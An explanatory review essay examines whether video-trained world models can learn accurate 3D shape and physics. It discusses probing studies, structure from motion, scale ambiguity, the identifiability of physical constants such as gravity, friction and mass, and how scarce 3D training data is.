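# Can world models learn physically accurate 3D representations from 2D video alone?

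## World models, 3D representations and learning from video alone

A video generator is an AI model that produces video frames, usually from a text prompt, a still image or earlier frames. When asked for a drone shot over a city, a current model returns several seconds of rooftops, avenues and traffic that look right from above. The clip does not show whether the model represents something close to a 3D city, with buildings that have backs and streets that keep their width when the camera drops between them, or has only learned very well how cities look from the air. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses this example and favors the second explanation, because the buildings fall apart when the camera moves through the streets below.

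Engineers train video generators to predict 2D images. Some researchers expect a model that learns to predict enough video to also learn the world's 3D structure and physics correctly, since that world produced the video. Others think a model also needs 3D data, geometry built into its design, or the chance to act. The debate often conflates four questions that can have different answers for the same model: whether researchers can read 3D structure from its internal features, whether its output is consistent in 3D, whether the motion it shows obeys physical laws, and whether it correctly predicts the effects of actions.

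### What people mean by a world model

In the broadest sense, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment looks or changes, sometimes in response to actions. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term's technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error, and from a loop that the field's textbooks have drawn for decades.

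An agent, such as a person, robot or program, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is the full description of the scene at that moment, including shapes, positions, velocities and materials. The agent never has access to the state itself, only to an observation, such as a video frame, that shows part of it. It uses that observation to choose its next action. Someone reaching for a cup sees its near side, but the state also includes its far side, its weight and the amount of coffee inside.

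Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the complete version as a probability distribution, which in words is:

$$P(\text{next state, next observation, reward} \mid \text{present state, action})$$

The bar means "given", and the reward is a score that measures how well the agent is doing. When the state is partly hidden, the model has to estimate it from the history of observations and actions. A generator trained on ordinary recordings covers much less of this formula. It models the observations, but its data contain no actions, and its training doesn't require any internal variable to correspond to the state.

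The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote the June 2026 taxonomy with the team at World Labs, a company that builds world models. It sorts systems by which part of the loop they output. A renderer outputs observations as pixels, and people judge it by how good the images look. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that another program can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action. The model behind the drone shot is a renderer, and Li also counts interactive systems that draw each new frame in response to a user's controls as renderers.

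Li also writes that all three draw on the same underlying knowledge, so a model that can render a cup from any angle should, in principle, be able to simulate a push and plan a grasp. Much of the dispute over video is about whether this holds in practice. Optimists expect that training a renderer hard enough will also produce a simulator. (World Labs sells tools that output explicit 3D, so it has a commercial interest in the distinction between the two.) *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) also distinguishes explicit world models, which have a separate dynamics function that a program can run forward, from implicit ones, whose predictive regularities are somewhere inside a large network. If a video generator represents a city at all, it does so implicitly, and researchers have to search the network for that representation.

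### How a model learns from video

Most current generators learn by reconstructing video clips that have been corrupted with noise. This method is usually called *diffusion* or *flow matching*, which *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) lists as the two dominant approaches. Flow matching is the simpler of the two to write down.

An encoder first compresses the clip. *FrameForge* (2026) describes the generator HunyuanVideo 1.5, whose encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each and time by a factor of 4, then stores 32 numbers at each remaining position. This reduces a 121-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels from about 335 million colour values to about 3.6 million numbers. Engineers call this a "3D" encoder, which can mislead because the three dimensions are height, width and time, not depth.

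The training program then mixes the compressed clip $x_0$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,z$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for the clean clip to 1 for pure noise, not time within the video. The network receives $x_t$, the noise level and usually a caption, and has to output $x_0 - z$, the direction from the noise to the clip. *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (2026) gives the training loss as the squared difference between the network's output and that direction, averaged over many clips, noise samples and noise levels. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise, follows the predicted direction in small steps down to $t = 0$, and decodes the result into frames.

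That loss has no terms for depth, mass or force. A network that tracks where the buildings are may well score better, because a tower that passes behind another has to reappear in the right place. 3D structure could therefore arise without being an explicit training target, but a network that produces the same pixels some other way gets the same score.

Another family of models predicts features instead of pixels. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, advocates the best-known version, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns a clip into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content. A second network predicts the features of a missing part from those of the visible part, and the loss compares the predicted features with the encoder's features for the missing part. Training needs some safeguard to stop the encoder from giving every clip the same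 features. Because the model predicts features, it can leave out unpredictable detail. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* gives the example of a football match, where predicting a goal does not require predicting every blade of grass.

The drawback is that such a model produces no picture to inspect, so claims about it rest on what others can extract from its features or do with them. AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, released a layered version, H-JEPA, in October 2026. According to 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in a Chinese science newspaper, it raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. A model could achieve that planning result with a rather crude representation of the maze's geometry.

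### What counts as a 3D representation

The clearest case is explicit 3D, where the model outputs a mesh, a cloud of points or a point map (an image in which every pixel carries the 3D coordinates of the surface it shows). Other programs can measure this geometry or simulate collisions with it. World Labs' Marble, for instance, outputs Gaussian splats, which are clouds of small translucent blobs that a computer can draw quickly, along with collision meshes for a physics engine. Explicit geometry can still be wrong, and World Labs warns that generated shapes can look correct but have intersecting surfaces or the wrong overall scale.

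A model that outputs only flat frames may still encode 3D structure in its internal features. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small network trained to read a quantity such as depth from another model's frozen features. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran clips through video generators, adding noise and performing a single denoising step, and recorded the activity of one layer. Their probe, a shallow network of four attention blocks, used the features of four frames from each clip to predict a point map, a depth map and the camera pose (the camera's position and orientation for each frame). The target values were pseudo-labels, computed by VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D from images, rather than measured from the scenes.

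The best generators did well on this test, but a strong enough probe could compute the geometry from any decent description of the frames. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the same probe on features from DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame in isolation, so the probe had to relate the frames to each other. The gap between a generator's score and DINOv2's is more informative than either score alone. Even a wide gap, though, doesn't show whether the generator uses its depth information when it generates frames.

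Another property is view consistency, which means that a single scene could have produced all the frames, however the model generated them. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a failure in which a generated dog loses its collar while running behind a love seat, and the love seat has become a sofa by the time the camera pans back. Genie 3, an interactive world model from Google DeepMind, did much better. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, reported that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. They called this consistency emergent because the model generates the world frame by frame, without an explicit 3D representation. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which describes the newer model, still lists drift as a limitation, since details and objects can shift as a session continues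 or the user moves around. Sessions last about a minute. Both accounts come from the developer, and neither gives a figure for geometric error. They do show that a model can keep its views fairly consistent for a while without an explicit 3D representation whose accuracy could be measured.

### What counts as physically accurate

A clip is plausible when a viewer finds nothing wrong with it. Renderers are designed to meet this standard, which is weaker than it sounds because viewers are bad at judging physical accuracy. Most people watching a ball fall from a ten-metre roof would object if it stopped halfway or fell at constant speed, but far fewer would object if it took two seconds to land instead of about 1.4.

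A stricter standard is that the motion obeys a physical law in relative terms. Without air resistance, a dropped ball covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 over successive equal intervals, which a viewer can check on a screen without knowing the height of the fall. The law should also hold in situations unlike those in the training data. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* uses this criterion to judge whether a model has learned the true law.

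The strictest standard requires correct values in metres, seconds and kilograms. The two-second fall can keep the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 and still not meet this standard. A ten-metre drop in two seconds implies a gravitational acceleration of 5 m/s², from $h = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. That is about half the Earth's, where the same drop takes about 1.4 seconds.

The error hardly matters for entertainment, but it can matter a great deal for machines that act. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the political scientist Amy Zegart describes a self-driving car that learns in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. The car learns to drive too fast in the rain, and it passes its safety test because the test runs in the same simulation. Braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road. For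 example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about 29 metres if $\mu$ is 0.7 and in about 51 metres if $\mu$ is 0.4. A simulation that used the right formula but set $\mu$ to 0.7 instead of 0.4 would underestimate the stopping distance by about 22 metres.

A 3D representation can have the right shape without the right absolute size. Huang and colleagues normalise the size of every scene before they score a probe, so a house and a doll's house of the same shape count as the same answer. A low error in their test is therefore evidence of correct shape, but not of correct size in metres.

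### What "alone" leaves out

Learning from video alone suggests observation-only learning, in which a model learns from recordings with no record of actions and no ability to act. But developers can supply or withhold at least five kinds of help independently, and "alone" may refer to the absence of any of them.

Depth maps and meshes give a model 3D information beyond the video itself. Camera poses do too, even though they contain no shapes, because knowing where the camera stood makes it much easier to work out where everything else is. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that works with both images and depth maps, each with an explicit camera pose. The model can output explicit 3D representations, namely point clouds and Gaussian splats, but because it uses depth maps and poses, it cannot show that video alone would have been enough.

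Pseudo-labels make it harder to say whether a model learned from video alone. If software computes camera poses by matching points across the video's frames, training arguably uses no outside data, only geometry built into the software. If the labels come from a network trained on 3D scans, training indirectly uses 3D supervision.

Simulated data raise a similar doubt. Game footage is 2D video, but the game engine renders each frame from exact 3D geometry and follows whatever physics the developers wrote. In the interview *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, the Genie team says that Genie 2 learned from a dataset combining 2D and 3D environments. To the extent that such environments are synthetic, a model trained on them learns from a simpler and more regular world than the real one.

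Many products differ from the video generators they are built on because they were also trained on action records. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a family of models that the company built on its video generator Gen-4.5 and then trained further to respond to camera poses, robot commands and audio. These models are action-conditioned, meaning that they take an action as input and predict the result. GWM-1's response to a robot command therefore reflects this later training as well as whatever Gen-4.5 learned from video. Captions are a sixth kind of help that the debate mostly ignores, although generators that lack the other five are usually trained with captions.

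Lastly, designers can build geometry into the model itself. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues represent a scene as 3D particles and small cubes of space, and predict how it changes as a two-armed robot acts on it. Their system renders every camera view from the same prediction, so the views agree by construction. It runs from recorded actions and can take in touch signals, so it relies on much more than video. Consistent 3D still does not guarantee correct physics. The developers warn that cloth will look strange if a user moves the arms somewhere the training data doesn't cover.

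## What video determines about a 3D world and what it leaves open

The expectation that a video generator will learn the real world's geometry and physics rests on an argument that its supporters rarely set out in full. It has three steps:

1. A perfect predictor matches the true distribution of video. It gives every possible clip the probability that the clip really has.
2. A 3D physical world produced that distribution.
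3. A perfect predictor therefore has to encode that world.

If this is right, all models trained enough on enough video should converge on the same representation of the world, including all of its physical structure, however engineers build them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a milder claim, that models which predict future frames can learn regularities over time, interactions between objects and some aspects of physical structure.

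### Perfect prediction and imperfect data

Step one is true of an ideal predictor. Under a squared-error loss such as flow matching's, the best answer is always an average. For each noisy clip, it is the average direction back to all the clean clips that could lie behind the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. A network that gave this average at every noise level would turn pure noise into clips with exactly the frequencies of real video. (JEPA models, which can discard detail, don't have to match any distribution of frames.)

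Real training uses a finite collection of clips, and a network would reach the lowest possible loss by memorising them and generating nothing else, which requires no knowledge of depth. Large generators don't reach that minimum, and they have to fill the gaps between clips somehow. Optimists expect them to use something like a 3D scene, because one compact rule covers more footage than a long list of examples. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how networks learn, and no theorem about perfect predictors supports it. Trained models can also fall well short of this expectation. In *The Flip Test* (2026), only two of eleven models beat chance when two nearly identical opening frames should have led to opposite outcomes.

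Step two has exceptions, such as cartoons. A cartoon character can run off a cliff and hang in the air until it looks down, and a predictor that matches all video has to predict this too. Cartoons do little harm to the argument because they look different from real footage, so a good enough predictor could keep one set of rules for drawings and another for street scenes.

Edited footage that looks ordinary causes more trouble. Editors slow clips down, speed them up, run them backwards and add effects. Suppose one in twenty clips of a falling ball runs at half speed and nothing in the picture shows it. Then one in twenty of the perfect predictor's falling balls should also run at half speed. A model could therefore match the distribution of video exactly and still show the wrong physics in a fixed share of its clips.

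*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) treats a video as a partial, lossy trace of a hidden world. Cuts change what is in view from one frame to the next, and compression and editing remove information. Different states of the world can therefore leave the same trace, which is a problem for step three.

### Two laws, one recording

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre under two different laws. Under one, the pull towards the centre weakens with distance as $1/r^2$, like gravity. Under the other, it grows in proportion to $r$, like the pull of a spring. In units where both pulls equal 1 at radius 1, an object at that radius with a speed of 1 needs an inward acceleration of $v^2/r = 1$ to stay on its circle. Both laws provide exactly that, so the two recordings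 are identical however long they run.

Yuan and Liu prove that with recordings of only the circular orbit, the worst-case error of any method cannot fall below a fixed level, even with more footage of that orbit or a larger model. Anyone choosing between the two laws from these recordings will be wrong half the time, however much footage or computation is used. A recording of the object released from rest at radius 2 does help, because its initial inward acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. With a fairly noisy sensor, choosing a law from a single reading of the radius shortly after release gives the wrong answer about 25% of the time, and averaging 16 such readings reduces this to about 0.3%.

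A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Circular orbits don't make the force law identifiable, but adding releases separates these two candidates. More generally, Yuan and Liu show that, under some technical conditions, a learner can recover a law to any accuracy exactly when every pair of different candidate laws predicts different results for some available experiment.

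This result leaves some room for optimism, because a model doesn't have to release the object itself if it has a clip of someone else doing so, and the internet holds footage of many things starting from many positions. Whether watching can always replace acting is a separate dispute about cause and effect. But the result does narrow step three, because a perfect predictor has to encode a difference between two worlds only if that difference shows up in the video. Some properties show up in video more than others, and shape shows up most.

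### How a moving camera reveals shape

A simple camera maps a point in the scene to the image by

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

Here $X$ is the point's sideways distance from the camera's line of sight, $Z$ is its depth, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $x$ is the point's distance from the centre of the picture. With $f = 1000$, a point 1 metre to the side at a depth of 5 metres lands 200 pixels from the centre. So does a point 2 metres to the side at 10 metres. Bennett et al. (1989) observe that infinitely many 3D interpretations are compatible with any one image, so any system that settles on one of them has a bias of some kind. (One of the compatible interpretations is a flat screen that shows the picture.)

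If the camera moves half a metre sideways, the image of a static point shifts by $fb/Z$, where $b$ is the distance the camera moved. The shift is 100 pixels at a depth of 5 metres and 50 pixels at 10 metres. The ratio of the shifts gives the ratio of the depths, even if $f$ and $b$ are unknown. In practice the camera also turns as it moves, and turning shifts the picture by amounts that don't depend on depth. A program therefore has to work out the camera's motion and the scene's shape together, a task called structure from motion.

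In 1979 Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough to determine the points' 3D arrangement and how the views relate to each other, except that the arrangement could be mirrored in the image plane. The points must not all lie in one plane, and the views must be without perspective, as through a very long lens. Counting equations makes this plausible. With one point as the origin, three views of the other three give 18 image coordinates. The 15 unknowns are the three points' nine 3D coordinates and three angles for each of the two later views. With only three points, there are 12 numbers for 12 unknowns, and Knill and Ramirez-Herran (2007), in *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision*, found a solution that is unique only locally, so a quite different arrangement might also fit.

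The theorem assumes that the object is rigid, which Bennett et al. treat as one of those biases. The three spare equations let a learner test this assumption, because points that move independently would almost never satisfy them by chance.

With perspective, two views are enough. *A computer algorithm for reconstructing a scene from two projections* (Longuet-Higgins, 1981) uses the fact that a point and the two camera positions always lie in one plane. Each point that appears in both images gives one linear equation for a 3-by-3 matrix, which encodes how the camera turned and in which direction it moved. The matrix has nine entries, but only their ratios matter, so eight matched points suffice. Four combinations of rotation and direction fit the matrix, but only one puts the points in front of both cameras. This version needs a known focal length, although with more views a program can usually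 estimate that too. Longuet-Higgins's later paper *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points* extends Ullman's result for four points and three views to perspective. According to the paper, the answer becomes sensitive to small measurement errors if the points nearly share a plane or the images are very similar.

The convergence argument works fairly well for shape. When a camera moves through a static scene, the video contains enough information to determine the scene's relative depths, and a model that predicts the next frame correctly must respond to those depths in some way.

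### Size, flatness and things that move

Video does not determine absolute size. Multiplying every $X$ and every $Z$ by ten leaves $fX/Z$ unchanged, and if the camera's path is enlarged by the same factor, the whole video stays the same. This is called the scale ambiguity, and extra views do not remove it. Film crews relied on it for decades when they shot miniature sets.

An instrument that responds to something other than light can determine a scene's scale. *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) analyses a camera combined with an inertial sensor of the kind found in phones. The sensor measures acceleration in metres per second squared, so comparing its readings with the motion in the video gives the scale. The camera's motion adds nothing to the reading at constant velocity, so the scale stays unknown until the camera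 speeds up, slows down or turns a corner.

Another ambiguity affects shape itself. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, start from marble reliefs that rise only five centimetres from the background but look fully rounded from the front. They considered matt surfaces seen without perspective under distant lights, and replaced the surface's depth $f(x,y)$ (here $f$ is a function, not the focal length) with

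$$\lambda f(x,y) + \mu x + \nu y$$

where $\lambda$ flattens or stretches the surface and the other two terms tilt it. For every such change they found matching changes to the surface's brightness and to the lights that leave the image identical, including its shadows. From a fixed viewpoint, no amount of footage under changing light can tell the original from the altered version.

Small movements don't resolve the ambiguity either. When an object turns by a small angle, a point on it moves across the image by roughly the angle times its depth relative to the axis. A face with half the depth that turns through twice the angle therefore gives the same motion. Only a large turn, towards a profile view, reveals the flattening. Belhumeur and colleagues assumed no perspective, an idealisation that footage shot through long lenses comes close to. Much television sport is filmed by a distant camera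 that turns on a fixed tripod. Because the camera never moves sideways, its footage contains no parallax, however many hours of it a training set includes.

Moving objects are harder still, because the theorems apply to each rigid body separately. A bird nearby and an aeroplane far away can trace the same path across the picture. The parallax of the buildings fixes the buildings' relative depths but not the bird's, so each moving object brings its own unknown scale. *Estimating Metric Poses of Dynamic Objects Using Monocular Visual-Inertial Fusion* (2018) calls this scale fundamentally unobservable from one camera, and then gets around it with an assumption. Let the camera be at $c$ and the object at $p$. If a program overestimates or underestimates the object's distance by a factor $s$, it places the object at

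$$c + s(p - c) = sp + (1-s)c$$

The last term is a scaled-down copy of the camera's own movement. The program can try different scales and choose the one at which the object's computed motion no longer contains that copy. This works only if the camera and the object move independently, so it fails when the camera operator follows the object, as often happens.

The two motions are independent in much of the world, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. A learner with a large collection of videos can also use many other regularities: feet touch the ground, so a walker is at the same depth as the pavement underfoot; doors are about the same height; and things fall.

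### A falling ball as a ruler

Suppose a level camera with $f = 1000$ pixels films a ball in free fall. The ball accelerates downwards at $g = 9.81$ m/s², and its image accelerates at

$$a = \frac{fg}{Z}$$

This comes to 1,962 pixels/s² for a ball 5 metres away and 981 pixels/s² for one at 10 metres. Anyone who knows $f$ and $g$ can therefore use the ball's acceleration in the video to calculate its distance in metres, which geometry alone could not provide.

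Measuring an object's size requires even less information. In *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video*, Bieler, Günel and colleagues (2019) convert pixels to metres by dividing $g$ by the object's acceleration in the image, without knowing the focal length or the distance. In the example, $9.81/1{,}962$ is 5 millimetres per pixel, so a ball 14.6 pixels across is 7.3 centimetres wide. The researchers dropped a tennis ball of that size in front of a real camera and measured it to within a centimetre at distances of up to four metres. They then filmed twelve people jumping and estimated their heights with an average error of 3.9 centimetres, compared with 6.5 for a neural network that judged height from appearance and 8.1 for guessing the population's mean height.

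*Gravity-Aware Monocular 3D Human-Object Reconstruction* (2021) uses the same principle to recover a thrown object's whole path in absolute units. Without air resistance, six numbers describe that path, three for the starting position and three for the starting velocity.

All of these methods need the true frame rate. Bieler and colleagues read it from the file's metadata, but that rate is wrong if an editor has since slowed the clip down. At half speed, the ball takes twice as long to cover the same pixels, and because acceleration involves time squared, its apparent acceleration falls fourfold. The ball at 5 metres now accelerates at about 490 pixels/s², so the formula puts it 20 metres away, and it seems to be 29 centimetres wide, a little larger than a basketball. Crews who film miniatures use this effect deliberately to make them look full-sized. A quarter-scale building collapses convincingly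 if the crew films it at twice the normal frame rate and projects it at the normal rate.

A single clip of a fall could therefore show a small, nearby ball played at half speed or a large, distant ball played at full speed. Other things in the shot, such as a clock or the way people walk, may show which it is. Without them, the clip determines only a combination of size, playback speed and gravity.

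Some consequences of gravity don't depend on any of the three. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, wanted to test generated clips, which have no true frame rate or real metres behind them. They therefore placed two balls at the same distance from the camera and dropped them together from heights $h_1$ and $h_2$. Since $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, the times have to satisfy

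$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

Video alone can determine some physical facts, such as that a ball takes twice as long to fall four times as far. This relationship holds on Earth or on the Moon, in close-up or at a distance, and at any constant playback speed.

A viewer may not use all the information in a picture. In *Gravitational acceleration as a cue for absolute size and distance?*, Hecht, Kaiser and Banks (1996) showed people simulated balls that rose and fell, and asked them to judge which ball they were seeing and how far away it was. In five experiments, the observers responded much more to the ball's average speed than to its acceleration. *Multisensory Integration and Internal Models for Sensing Gravity Effects in Primates*, a review, reports that human vision is about five times worse at discriminating acceleration than velocity. A generator could have the same weakness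 or a different one, and we can't determine which from identifiability.

### Which constants of a law a video can fix

As with gravity, measuring other physical constants from video requires a known length if their units include length and a known time interval if their units include time. Dimensionless ratios require neither.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, worked this out for damped oscillations, such as a weight bobbing on a spring, which follow the equation

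$$z'' + \gamma_1 z' + \gamma_0 z = 0$$

A network turned each frame into a single number, and training adjusted the network and the two constants together until the numbers satisfied the equation. Wang and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions the learned number can differ from the real position only by a scale factor and an offset. Neither affects $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_0$, so the constants are correct even though the network never learns how many centimetres the weight moves. If the swinging dies away gradually, one clip of at least two full swings is enough. If the damping is so strong that the weight doesn't swing, the proof requires three different clips.

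The proof assumes that the time between frames is known. If footage were slowed to half speed and the learner didn't account for it, the estimate of $\gamma_1$ would be half its true value and that of $\gamma_0$ a quarter. The proof also assumes that the form of the equation is known, which gives the learner much of the physics before it sees any video. Finally, it assumes that the scene's appearance changes smoothly with the weight's position and depends on little else. Most online video doesn't come close to meeting this last condition, though controlled recordings do.

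Much of the same team extended the analysis to more complicated laws in *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (2026). If the spring stiffens as it stretches, the force gains a term $\beta z^3$, and $\beta$ does depend on the unit of length. Changing the unit changes $\beta$ but not the video, so finding its value requires one known distance. The team also filmed a real falling ball from the side and used the ball's diameter to obtain $g = 9.37$ m/s². This reverses Bieler's method, which uses a known $g$ to find the ball's size. One of the two must be known, because the video alone can't determine both.

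Their experiment on air resistance shows how much the variety of the footage matters. They simulated videos of a cart on a spring and fitted a drag coefficient. With six speeds, all in the same direction, the median error in that coefficient was 45%, even though the network tracked the cart's position to within about 1%. With only two speeds but motion in both directions, the error fell to 1.3%. When the cart moved in only one direction, drag couldn't be distinguished from a distortion in the network's own measure of position, so the network could track the cart accurately and still get the drag wrong.

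### Why mass is harder

When a block slides across a table and comes to rest, friction slows it with a force of $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $m$ is the mass. Dividing by $m$ gives a deceleration of $\mu g$, which doesn't depend on mass. A wooden block and a lead block with the same $\mu$ therefore slow down identically, and for the same reason two balls of different weight fall side by side.

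Friction is much easier to determine from video. If something falls in the same clip at the same depth as the sliding block, $\mu$ is the block's deceleration in pixels/s² divided by the falling object's acceleration in the same units. With 589 pixels/s² for the slide and 1,962 for the fall, $\mu$ is 0.3, regardless of the camera's distance or the playback speed.

Mass begins to show when objects push on each other. Suppose object A moves at 2 m/s and hits object B, which is at rest. Afterwards A moves backwards at 0.5 m/s and B moves forwards at 1.5 m/s. Momentum is the same before and after, so

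$$2m_A = -0.5\,m_A + 1.5\,m_B$$

and $m_A/m_B = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. The ratio needs no metres or seconds, since doubling every speed leaves it unchanged. The clip also shows that the collision lost no energy, because the objects separate at 2 m/s, the same speed at which they met. But it contains no kilograms. Masses of 0.6 and 1 kilogram would give this video, and so would 600 and 1,000.

To estimate mass in kilograms, a learner has to recognise an object or material. A tennis ball weighs about 58 grams, and a block that looks like oak and measures ten centimetres on each side probably weighs about 700 grams. These guesses are usually good, but they rely on what such objects are typically like, so they are unreliable for a sealed cardboard box whose contents are hidden. If the box only slides and falls, the footage can't show whether it is full. To reveal that, the box has to hit or bend something,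 or someone has to strain to lift it.

### What a perfect predictor would have to encode

The convergence argument holds in a narrower form. A perfect predictor has to encode anything that affects some video in the distribution, but it need not encode anything else, because doing so wouldn't improve its predictions. The table sorts the quantities by whether video alone determines them and, if not, whether regularities of the world do.

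| Quantity | Video alone | Video plus regularities of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a rigid scene and the camera's path, apart from size | Yes, if the camera moves far enough | Yes |
| Ratios of fall times, and of masses that collide | Yes | Yes |
| Friction coefficient of a sliding object | Yes, if something falls in the same clip | Yes |
| Relative size and depth of an object that moves independently | No | Usually, from contact with the ground or familiar size |
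| Distances and speeds in metres and seconds | No | Yes, from gravity and the true playback speed, or from objects of known size |
| Mass in kilograms | No | Roughly, for familiar objects and materials |
| Mass of a sealed box that only slides or falls | No | No |
| A force law at distances that no clip covers | No | Only if the form of the law is already known |
| Parts of a scene that no frame shows | No | A likely guess at best |

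The rows on metres, seconds and kilograms weaken the optimists' case less than they seem to. If every length in the world doubled, gravity's acceleration doubled too, and all other forces adjusted to match, every video would stay the same, so no predictor could detect the change. Acting on the world wouldn't necessarily reveal the scale either. Yuan and Liu describe a system with an unknown response to a push and an unknown sensor gain, linked so that a stronger response with a weaker sensor gives the same readings. New kinds of pushes can't separate the two, no matter how many are tried, but measuring a single object of known size can.

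But the doubling has to apply to the whole world at once. Balls in different clips fall under the same gravity, and people are about the same height everywhere, so a model that had learned those regularities would have only one unknown factor for all its footage. A few captions with correct heights, or a stopwatch in shot, could then calibrate everything. If the model's implied gravity varied from clip to clip, however, no single conversion would correct it.

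## The argument that 3D data are too scarce

Even if video leaves some quantities undetermined, it may be the only large enough source of data. Language and image models became capable by training on enormous datasets, the argument goes, so a capable model of the 3D world will need one too. 3D data are much too scarce for that, while the internet is full of video. A model's 3D understanding will therefore have to come mainly from video.

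In the June 2026 taxonomy from World Labs, Fei-Fei Li wrote that data with explicit geometry, material properties and physical annotations are "orders of magnitude scarcer" than the internet video that renderers learn from. Li listed this shortage among the field's hardest open problems but did not conclude that video is enough. Scarcity alone couldn't support that conclusion, because a shortage of 3D data doesn't change what information video contains.

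### How much 3D data there is

In *Objaverse-XL*, Deitke, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 10.2 million 3D objects from the web, about 200 times as many as in ShapeNet, previously a standard dataset. The total slightly overstates the supply of good 3D data. About 3.5 million of the objects are designs for 3D printing and have no colour. Another 71,000 are scans made with a phone app, and a classifier classified 38% of the views rendered from them as bad, for instance because nobody had scanned the back of the object.

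Collections of real objects and places are smaller. Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (2021) paid people to film everyday objects from all sides for *Common Objects in 3D* (CO3D). Liu, Tayal and colleagues (2025) did the same with over 1,000 kinds of object for *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (uCO3D). Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had collectors film places such as restaurants and shopping malls, mostly with phones, for *DL3DV-10K*. More recently, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialVID*, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SceneScribe-1M*, computed camera poses and depth for large amounts of existing online video.

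| Dataset | Size | Origin of the 3D information |
|---|---|---|
| Objaverse-XL | 10.2 million objects | Mostly designers' files, some scans |
| OmniObject3D | 6,000 real objects | 3D scanners |
| CO3D | 19,000 videos of objects | Computed from the videos |
| uCO3D | 170,000 videos of objects | Computed from the videos |
| DL3DV-10K | 10,510 videos of places, roughly 240 to 470 hours | Computed from the videos |
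| SpatialVID | 7,089 hours of online video | Computed from the videos |
| SceneScribe-1M | 4,191 hours of online video | Computed from the videos |

Video generators need millions of hours of footage, according to Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026). The robot world model DreamDojo trained on 44,000 hours. Even one million hours is about 140 times the length of SpatialVID and at least 2,000 times that of DL3DV-10K, so Li is right that the gap is "orders of magnitude".

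### Whether 3D models need as much data

The article from Brown University nevertheless disputes that 3D models need datasets of that size. It is a reply to the researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who had called 3D a hand-crafted representation. The article suggests that a model may learn more from each 3D example than from each 2D one. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects from text or images, trained on fewer than one million objects. The reconstruction models DUSt3R and VGGT trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds.

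The original papers broadly support these figures. Xiang, Lv and colleagues trained TRELLIS on 500,000 objects (*Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation*, 2024). *Text-Image Conditioned 3D Generation* (2026) describes that set as a filtered selection, much of it from Objaverse-XL, that includes professionally made models of furniture and household goods. *DUSt3R* (2023) reports 8.5 million image pairs from eight datasets.

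Pairs are an awkward unit for measuring VGGT's training data, because each training example is a group of 2 to 24 frames from one scene. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VGGT's successor was trained on 4 million scenes, more than 15 times as many as VGGT. VGGT therefore learned from fewer than about 270,000 scenes, which makes the comparison with video generators look even more striking.

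But according to a footnote in the Brown article, DUSt3R and VGGT also benefit from 2D pretraining, which "likely helps learn low-level features". This caveat deserves more than a footnote. *VGGT* (2025) uses DINOv2, the image model from the probing experiments, to turn each picture into features before any 3D training begins. DUSt3R builds on a pretraining task in which a network fills in the hidden parts of one photograph using another photograph of the same scene.

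TRELLIS, which the footnote omits, also relies on 2D pretraining. As described in *WorldGrow* (2025), TRELLIS represents an object by rendering it from many sides, running DINOv2 on the renders and projecting the resulting features onto small cubes in space. These systems show that models can learn a lot from a fairly small amount of 3D data when they build on 2D pretraining. They don't show how much models could learn from the same data without it.

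The tasks also differ. A reconstruction model receives several views that determine most of a scene's shape, and TRELLIS only has to produce single objects, whereas a video generator has to learn how people walk, how water splashes and what thousands of other things look like. A fair test of sample efficiency would train similar models on both kinds of data for the same task. The Brown article calls its comparison an empirical observation that needs further quantification.

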